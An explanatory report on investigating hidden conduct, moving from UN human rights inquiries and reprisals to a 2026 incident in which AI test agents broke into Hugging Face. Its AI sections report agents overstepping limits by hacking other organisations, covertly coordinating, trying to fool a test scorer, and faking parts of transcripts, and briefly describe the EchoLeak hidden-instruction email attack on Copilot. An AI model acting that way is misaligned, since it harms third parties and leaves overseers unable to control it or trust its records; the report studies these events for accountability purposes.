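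The Human Rights Council's handling of a complaint about Tajikistan shows what can happen when the result also stays secret. This was a different procedure, in which governments, rather than a committee of independent experts, consider complaints in private. Human Rights Watch objected that the Council's agenda listed a closed meeting on Tajikistan with no public information about it. The Council then discontinued the complaint without public discussion. Its president said Tajikistan had presented "measures and commitments", but did not publish them.

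Human Rights Watch reported that Tajikistan's government represses the Pamiri minority in the east of the country. Security forces killed about 40 people after protests there in May 2022, and courts tried more than 200 residents behind closed doors. Victims could not testify in the UN Human Rights Council's complaint procedure. According to Human Rights Watch, the procedure apparently receives up to 15,000 communications a year, and the public learns very little about them.

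Tajikistan may have made useful promises that it would have refused to make in public. But Pamiri prisoners' families, journalists and foreign embassies can't hold the government to promises they haven't seen. Human Rights Watch wants the Council to hold a public discussion to follow up on the commitments. Publishing the commitments would be a smaller step that would still let outsiders check whether Tajikistan had kept them.

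The criticism applies only in part to treaty-body inquiries. With Tajikistan, the public learned that a complaint existed but not what it said or what came of it. A treaty body, by contrast, tends to keep an inquiry confidential while it is under way and publish at least a summary afterwards. The Committee against Torture would still be open to the same criticism if it completed an inquiry and used its discretion to publish nothing.

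### Protection against reprisals

A reprisal is punishment or intimidation of someone for cooperating with an inquiry. In 2015 the chairs of the human rights treaty bodies endorsed the San José Guidelines, which set out principles and practical measures against reprisals. The United Nations' *Practices of the human rights treaty bodies on intimidation and reprisals* (2024) describes how the treaty bodies use them. To prevent reprisals, treaty bodies can accept confidential submissions, meet sources in closed session, and remind states of their duty not to punish anyone for cooperating.

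Each treaty body also has a member or group responsible for reprisals, often called a rapporteur. The rapporteur first assesses an allegation in confidence. If it appears well founded, the rapporteur informs the committee's chair and may propose protection, but only with the informed consent of the person at risk, relatives or representatives. The rapporteur can write to the government and set a deadline for a reply, meet its ambassador privately, or alert other UN bodies and local protection networks. If that fails, the committee can issue a press release, publish the correspondence, or describe the case in its inquiry report. Consent matters at each step because a letter about a detainee may make the guards angrier.

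All these measures depend on persuasion, because a rapporteur can't move a witness to another country, place a guard at a door or suspend a prosecution. At a meeting in January 2023, treaty body experts complained of uncooperative states and a culture of denial. The chairs later expressed concern about their own capacity to protect human rights defenders and warned against dealing only with governments.

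A case concerning Russia shows how slow the exchange can be. A man who had complained to the Committee against Torture said that the authorities were targeting him for it. UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations and Reprisals* summarizes an account of the case given in April 2026 by the committee's rapporteur, Peter Vedel Kessing. The committee wrote to Russia in January 2025, and Russia denied the allegations. The man then reported new reprisals. The committee decided to write to Russia again and to ask the man's lawyer about his health.

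Nobody knows how common reprisals are. The treaty bodies saw a slight fall in allegations between February 2023 and February 2024, but the UN secretariat could not say whether states were behaving better, preventive work was succeeding, or people had become too frightened to take part. The UN counted 1,281 substantive submissions to the treaty bodies in 2023, of which 791 (62%) were confidential, though some came from the UN's own country offices, which routinely submit most of theirs in confidence.

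In the same period, the Committee against Torture received no sufficiently substantiated allegation of reprisals connected with an inquiry. This is weak evidence that confidentiality protects witnesses, since the committee conducts few inquiries and a frightened witness may not report a threat. The committee found that people in Belarus who alleged torture, and their lawyers, faced threats of reprisals. Ana Racu, one of the two members who ran that inquiry, was also the committee's rapporteur on reprisals at the time of the report.

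Official bodies may also fear reprisals. The disability committee reported that Mexico's National Human Rights Commission censored its findings about institutions for this reason. Some Mexican organisations had been warned of legal action if they kept helping people who wanted to leave the institutions. An investigator who reads a mild report by a national watchdog should therefore ask what the watchdog left out.

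A prison visit can endanger the people investigators interview. In 2023 the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a UN body that inspects places of detention, heard that a detainee had suffered for speaking to its delegation. It wrote to the government, met its diplomats, and asked about the person's health and what the authorities had done to investigate. Investigators who enter a prison therefore need a way to check afterwards on the people they interviewed.

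### The Burundian lawyers

The Committee against Torture issued the clearest ruling on reprisals in November 2025, in a case against Burundi. The case arose from a public review of the country's record, not a confidential inquiry. Four Burundian lawyers, Armel Niyongere, Dieudonné Bashirahishize, Vital Nshimirimana and Lambert Nigarura, had publicly condemned the violent suppression of protests in 2015 and fled abroad. The following year they contributed to a report by Burundian organisations for the committee, and three of them travelled to Geneva for the review.

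Burundi's delegation skipped the second half of the two-day review to protest the committee's use of information from civil society. That same day, a prosecutor in Burundi asked a court to disbar the four lawyers, according to Scoop's *Burundi* (2025), which reprints the UN's press release. The court disbarred three and suspended the fourth.

The committee responded quickly. UN Geneva's *Burundi torture review* (2016) reports that the committee wrote to Burundi's ambassador that August, seeking urgent reassurance that nobody would suffer for cooperating. It wrote again in February 2017. Burundi answered neither letter. In 2019, its attorney general and the head of its supreme court ordered the seizure of the lawyers' property.

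The International Service for Human Rights helped the lawyers bring an individual complaint on 19 March 2020 (ISHR, *Burundi*, 2020). The committee upheld it on 21 November 2025. It found that Burundi had breached article 13 of the torture convention by taking reprisals against them, and article 22(3) by refusing to take part in the complaint procedure. It called on Burundi to restore their licences and property, compensate them and prevent any repetition.

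The committee inferred the motive from the timing and from Burundi's failure to explain it, as it had no document in which an official admitted the motive. The inference is convincing for the disbarments, because the prosecutor acted on the day the delegation walked out. The evidence about the property is weaker. A 2022 report by the UN Secretary-General, which ISHR reproduces, says that Burundi had accused the lawyers of joining an attempted coup, sentenced them in their absence to life imprisonment, and ordered compensation that included seizing their families' assets. Burundi could have argued that the seizures followed from that case, but it never made this argument to the committee. The coup charges may themselves have been a way to punish critics.

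The committee's reasoning also stretches the text of Article 13 somewhat. The article gives people who say they were tortured the right to complain to their own country's authorities, and requires the state to protect complainants and witnesses. The committee applied that protection to lawyers who had given information to the committee itself. This seems sensible, since a witness has little protection if he can safely complain only to the police who beat him. ISHR's *Burundi retaliation against lawyers who spoke out for human rights* (2025) calls the decision a precedent for the whole UN human rights system. But ISHR supported the complainants, and other treaty bodies apply different treaties and need not follow the decision.

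ISHR also quotes the committee's view that reprisals are a form of cruel treatment and may in some circumstances amount to torture. The committee was restating a general position, and the breaches it reportedly found in this case were of articles 13 and 22(3).

The decision came more than nine years after the lawyers cooperated with the committee. Many witnesses could not bring such a case, because only 71 of the convention's 174 States parties had accepted individual complaints by May 2024. Before witnesses decide whether to speak, investigators should tell them that a complaint may take years or may not be available to them. Investigators should also record the date the state learned that each witness was cooperating, since the Burundian lawyers could prove their case largely because the prosecutor had acted on the day of the walkout.

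## What outsiders can learn about an AI incident, and who can compel the rest

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line.) No human rights treaty body could have opened an inquiry into OpenAI, because human rights treaties bind states. But anyone investigating the break-in would have faced the same problem that treaty bodies usually face, because OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own conduct.

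### Five questions and who can answer them

The investigator of a serious AI incident has to find out what happened, whose system did it, what instructions the system had, which safeguards were on, and what the developer knew and when. The victim can usually work out much of what happened from its own logs. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, and network providers can help identify the system's owner because they know which customer was using a machine or an internet address. The developer normally holds the rest of the evidence.

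Much of what outsiders can learn depends on who was running the model. A customer who was using it may have its own copies of the instructions and outputs, but if the developer was testing the model on its own computers, there may be no outside copy.

| Question | Victim | Cloud, network or software provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | What the attacker opened, copied or changed on the victim's systems | Activity on rented machines and connections between them | What the agents did elsewhere, and their written reasoning |
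| Whose system was it? | Addresses and accounts the attacker used | The customer behind an address or account | Which model, in which run |
| What instructions did it have? | Only guesses from its behaviour | Usually nothing | Prompts, task files, messages between agents |
| Which safeguards were on? | Nothing | Usually nothing | Settings for the run |
| What did the developer know, and when? | Dates of its own contacts with the developer | Dates of any reports the developer sent them | Alerts, staff messages, decisions |

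### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an attacker had entered part of its internal systems, taken credentials and moved between several clusters of machines over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company worked from a log of more than 17,000 events. It identified which systems the attacker had reached and concluded that a group of AI agents had carried out the attack without a person directing each step. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

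The company did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested, incorrectly, that they were using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model with no restrictions.

Some of the best evidence was on a third party's machine. The agents had taken over a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the internet, and they ran much of the attack from there. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion. It used them to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which it matched with its own logs, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An investigator who arrived a month later would have needed Modal's help, and the logs might have been gone.

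Outsiders may also lack the tools to read such evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. An inquiry that expects no help from developers should have such a model ready before it receives any logs.

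### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's own internal systems. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that it had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

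Hugging Face's evidence therefore included a pointer to OpenAI, and may have included others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions that some agents could not use Hugging Face's site on 10 July because it classified them as bots connecting from an OpenAI server. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its researchers worked at OpenAI's offices after the attack.

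An outsider with these clues and a court order to the providers involved could probably have identified OpenAI. But a server's name doesn't prove who was using it. A stranger might have broken into OpenAI's server and attacked from there, as the agents did with the Modal customer's machine. OpenAI's records ruled that out and identified the models. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and most or all of the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* divides the evidence in much the same way, with the victim showing how the attack unfolded and OpenAI identifying the attacker.

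### What only OpenAI's records could show

To outsiders, the attack on Hugging Face looked like thousands of actions from many short-lived machines. METR could count the agents because OpenAI gave it their messages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. A few assigned work to the rest.

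The agents' instructions were also only in OpenAI's records. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Under their instructions, they could use only that flaw and would fail if they used anything else. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. An investigator who had only the victim's logs could reasonably have suspected that somebody had ordered the attack, and might have spent months looking for that person. The agents did give one another assignments, which they may have taken as instructions. One OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

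The outside account of the agents' motive was nearly right. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions so that they could cheat. METR agreed about the cheating but thought that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, and many of the agents on the message board had one of these. They had already worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it.

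METR's explanation is better supported because it rests on what the agents wrote while they were working. The two accounts also overlap, since METR describes many agents downloading private datasets. Hugging Face's inference was not wholly independent, because the company published the timeline after OpenAI had disclosed that the agents were taking a test.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating "under reduced safeguards". In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. METR thought one of these safeguards, a filter for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had not agreed with OpenAI to test this.

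### What OpenAI knew before the attack

A finding of negligence would turn mainly on what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Nearly all the public evidence on this comes from OpenAI's own report, which gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
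- On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal software store. Staff found the next day that someone or something had gained administrator control of it.
- On 7 July, after making repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the managers handling incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' communication meant.

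OpenAI had little reason to invent facts this embarrassing, so the dates are probably right. But the company has an obvious interest in how people judge what its managers understood, and nobody outside can check that without the managers' messages or testimony. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an expert assisting its lawyers, so the company may be able to claim legal privilege over that work.

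On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software store, about the weakness its own agents had used. JFrog should therefore have a dated message showing that OpenAI knew about it five days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The message may not mention agents, but an investigator could ask JFrog for it without OpenAI's permission.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked METR to add the last one. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour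 arose in training, how much damage was done, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the review to 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. METR therefore saw almost nothing from the weeks when OpenAI received its warnings.

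The researchers could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. Their first sample was about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and wrote) that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection left gaps. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, and METR revised its report substantially. To check whether the larger set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. Any investigator who depends on files selected by the other side could use the same check.

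METR could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who volunteered their time, but it had no power to summon the on-call staff who let the June test continue.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR's researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, read much of them. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. This weakens METR's account of motives and individual episodes more than its rough totals, which the researchers could partly check against the messages.

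The records may also have been unreliable. Agents had faked small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments that were easy to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained much wider control of OpenAI's systems. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. Investigators of an AI incident therefore have to check whether the AI system altered the records, just as investigators in Moscow had to check whether people had changed the laboratory's database.

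OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report to the company. METR states that the report notes every other removal important to its conclusions. One was information about how the main model was trained and used, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to explain the behaviour.

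METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission makes them easier to trust. A body with a legal right of access would not have to worry about losing future invitations.

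### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing examined the case on 6 October.

By the time of the report, any record of the access was more than ten weeks old. A portal's operator can search for unfamiliar accounts and unusual requests only if it still has its logs, and a network provider that deletes connection records after a month would have had none left. Hugging Face was able to seize evidence because it caught the attack in progress.

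The delay after August is a different problem, because the explanation is inside OpenAI. An investigator would want to know who recognised the access, whom they told, and who decided when to inform Australia. Members of parliament can ask a company's representatives these questions in public, but without the internal messages they have little to check the answers against.

### Who can compel a developer to answer

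Several public authorities can demand information from AI developers, but their powers are narrow or untested in cases like these.

| Authority | What it can demand | From whom | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act articles 91 and 92 | Documents and information; access to a model, including its source code | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
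| European Commission, AI Act article 93 | Compliance, measures to reduce a serious risk, or withdrawal of a model | The same providers | The same fine |
| California, frontier AI law (SB 53) | Report of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers of the most powerful models | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Report of a safety incident within 72 hours | Large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
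| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and testimony | Anyone likely to have relevant information | A court order to comply, then punishment for contempt |
| Committees of Australia's federal parliament | Attendance, testimony and documents | People and companies within Australia's reach | Up to A$25,000 for a company; A$5,000 or six months in prison for a person |

The European Commission has the strongest powers designed for AI. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent information requests that month. Under article 91, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) for the documents the law requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk on a European scale, article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. Under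 article 101, it can fine providers, including for incomplete or misleading answers. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

These articles don't let the Commission search an office or force an employee to answer questions. They also may not cover the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. The Commission could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, also took part, and that providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. That would justify questions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could still argue that the rest of the attack, about 95 per cent by number of agents, is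 outside the law. The exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but this phrase refers to planned trials and would not easily fit a test that escaped.

California's and New York's laws mainly require developers to report incidents, and the developer first judges whether an incident qualifies. California's definition mostly covers events that cause death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents' faked records might qualify, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, but a lawyer could argue either way. If a developer decides it has nothing to report, the state may never learn enough to disagree.

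California reduces this danger by protecting employees who manage such risks if they report serious concerns to the authorities. New York's shorter deadline will help preserve evidence, but the law was not yet in force when the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents happened. Neither law gives officials a right to inspect a developer's logs, though a state attorney general who suspects a violation can generally demand documents under other powers.

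The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). It can send civil investigative demands to cloud providers, contractors and former employees as well as the developer, so it could collect independent copies of records and compare them. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, which takes time. It also has to connect its questions to the laws it enforces, for example by asking whether a company misled customers about its safety precautions. It normally keeps what it collects confidential, so other investigators may not be able to use it for years.

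A parliamentary committee can ask about almost anything, and its hearings are usually public, but it has less power over people abroad. An Australian committee can summon the manager of a local office, but it can't easily punish an executive in San Francisco, and a fine of A$25,000 would be trivial for a large developer. Committees do better when someone who has the documents is in the country. In 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before a British committee investigating Facebook, the committee ordered the head of another American company, who was visiting London, to hand over internal Facebook papers that his company had obtained in a lawsuit. He complied, and the committee published them.

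**Criminal investigators.** Police with a warrant can enter premises and seize computers, which none of the authorities in the table can do under the powers listed there. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law. One obstacle is that the law's principal offences require intentional access, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agents did. To get a warrant, investigators would need probable cause to believe somebody had committed a crime, which they might not have without the internal records they were seeking.

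If a developer refuses a lawful demand, it may have to pay a fine or defend itself in court, but the authority still won't have the records. Any adverse inference from the refusal will be weak unless the authority demanded something specific.

### What developers offer voluntarily

Since September 2026 the leading developers have promised outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

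Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, the six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for removals only in defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. No European or American authority in the table could compel the same day-to-day contact with staff.

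These terms are clearly better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the right to redact matters even when evaluators see a great deal. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating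 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He added that the assessment had begun before the new programme and was separate from it. The reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risks METR was studying. But readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, as they do with a treaty body's short summary account.

OpenAI's promise has so far produced less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed purposes. The team will examine training and internal use as well as tests, and may publicly describe the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026),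 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. On the published terms he is right, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may extend it.

Evaluators inside a company could notice an incident before anyone else reports it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders who test only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants this work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the facts support it, since the main model was never going to reach outside testers. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources,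 or if companies ignore the results.

Financial ties can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which other evaluators argue that nobody should assess a developer with which they do significant business. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are still unsettled.

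All these arrangements depend on the developer's continued consent. METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, which it can do because Anthropic agreed. It would have no right to the records of a developer that had signed no agreement, or of one that withdrew its cooperation after an incident.

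## How to run an inquiry into an AI developer that refuses access

No treaty provides for an international inquiry into an AI developer. The design below combines the procedures of the treaty bodies, the ILO and ICAO with proposals from researchers and legislators in 2025 and 2026. Each proposal is credited to its authors, and the other choices are inferences from what helped or hindered earlier inquiries.

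### Legal basis and the host state's duties

The treaty model does not cover AI developers, because a company is not a State party. The Committee against Torture could investigate Egypt without a visit because Egypt had joined the convention. No developer has accepted a comparable obligation, so someone has to create one.

States could sign a treaty in which each promises to make the companies on its territory cooperate with an inquiry, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws that apply its bans to people and firms. This would give an inquiry legal backing, but the negotiations could take years, and a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers.

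An existing international organisation could appoint a panel by vote, as the ILO's Governing Body did for Myanmar. The panel might start within weeks, but it could only ask the developer for access. Developers could also agree in advance to cooperate with inquiries. A health ministry might require this of any company it buys AI services from. WADA used similar leverage to get into the Moscow laboratory. Such a contract wouldn't help a hospital harmed by a model it hadn't bought.

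For now, a vote is the most realistic basis for an inquiry. The panel should belong to the UN or another organisation whose investigators have legal immunity, because companies may sue them. In the 1990s Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune. Members of a private panel who blamed a developer for a patient's death would have no such immunity.

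The inquiry then depends heavily on the host state, meaning the state where the developer has its headquarters or data centres. That state should have to order the developer to preserve records, compel it to produce specified ones, and stop it from punishing witnesses. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a report by the policy organisation The Future Society, describes existing mechanisms for responding to cross-border AI risks as inadequate. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, notes that the report's recommendations include statutory access to incident data. If a host state accepted such duties and then ignored them, the panel could find the state in breach, even without enough evidence to judge the developer.

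### What opens an inquiry, and who conducts it

A threshold of systematic violations would exclude most AI incidents, since a single event can do all the damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is a better starting point. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the definition as covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The word "irreversible" is a weakness, because a three-day outage of a hospital's systems might not qualify unless a patient was seriously harmed. The definition also leaves out near misses, which the public AI Incident Database includes.

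Written criteria can fail in practice. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria for escalating an incident on ten real and constructed cases, and found design patterns that systematically lead to missed incidents. LawAI, a legal research group, likewise doubts that the Hugging Face breach meets California's reporting criteria. A broad trigger for inquiries is therefore safer. The panel should be able to act on information from anyone and open an inquiry into a single grave event or a near miss that could have caused grave harm.

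Sometimes only the developer knows that an incident happened. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that a trigger works only if its designers know what data each party holds at each stage. Mandatory reports would help. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Hugging Face's CEO, Clem Delangue, wants companies to disclose attacks by their agents, and his proposal centres on the agents' traces (The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*). Intelligence services are another source. *Verifying International Agreements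 on AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A tip that the panel can't examine may be enough to open an inquiry, but it isn't enough to support a finding.

Either governments or the panel could decide whether to open an inquiry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require consensus in an executive council before any challenge inspection, so one friendly government could protect a developer by blocking it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Treaty bodies decide for themselves whether to open an inquiry, and an AI panel should too, because the inquiry has to open before the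 logs expire.

Three members would be enough if one had run complex hearings, one had investigated computer intrusions, and one had trained or operated large models. The draft treaty would require both the requesting and the inspected party to approve the inspectors. This makes it harder to accuse the team of bias, but it lets either party stall by rejecting names. It would be faster to choose from a standing list of experts and let the parties object only on grounds such as a financial tie. Such ties will be common because many people who understand these systems have worked for a developer or taken money from one.

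### Preserving the logs

After the complaint about Belarus, 731 days passed before the UN Committee against Torture was refused a visit. Its witnesses could still describe their beatings, but computer logs are often deleted on a schedule. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports how long some developers keep them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers have nothing stored, unless the law required it.

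The last column of the table shows when records made on the day of the Belarus complaint would have expired.

| Records | Retention period | Expiry, counting from 4 September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a zero-retention agreement | Normally none | The same day |
| Anthropic, ordinary customer use | 30 days by default | 4 October 2020 |
| Amazon's cloud service, standard history of account activity | 90 days | 3 December 2020 |
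| High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act | At least six months, once the duty applies | 4 March 2021 at the earliest |
| Anthropic, detected policy breaches | Up to two years | 4 September 2022 at the latest |

Even the longest of these periods would have ended a day before Belarus refused. The EU's six-month minimum won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the Act's rules on logging and documentation as preconditions for investigating incidents, but warns against limiting AI forensics to what the law requires. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a developer's internal tests, and the periods for customers don't show how long a developer keeps records of such tests.

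Records therefore have to be preserved before any dispute about access. The panel can ask the developer to keep them but cannot order it to. Police have a quicker route under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members include the United States. They can contact a counterpart abroad at any hour and ask it to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request to obtain it. In the United States, a government request obliges cloud and communications companies to preserve records for 90 days, and the government can renew it for another 90. The convention is for criminal investigations, so the victim's state has to open one to use this route.

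A preservation order should be broad, though the later request for documents should be narrow. Nobody knows in the first week which records will matter, and keeping them does not expose secrets. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator may need: prompts, outside information the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, logs from the surrounding software, and a record of changes to the model. The order should also cover staff messages, safety alerts and the model itself. To rerun an incident properly, investigators need the same version of the model in the same environment, and an update can remove both.

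### The request for access, and the refusal

The request should name specific items, such as "the agent's transcript from 02:00 to 06:00 on 1 March". If it asks for "all relevant records", the developer can argue about what is relevant. Refusing a specific request also carries more weight as evidence, for the reasons the *Timurtaş* judgment illustrates.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025, to show why outsiders need more than public information. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could describe the attack from public sources, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised that they weren't and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed Copilot's logs and reasoning, and the documentation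 of Microsoft's defences.

Deadlines in the treaty procedures are months long. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow 24 hours for entry, which suits a site where someone may be destroying evidence but is too short for a company to find the right files. A panel could allow three days for written confirmation that the developer has preserved its records, two weeks for logs and a month for interviews. Each letter should state that the inquiry will continue without the developer if it misses the deadline, since the committee avoided further waiting in the Egypt case by saying this.

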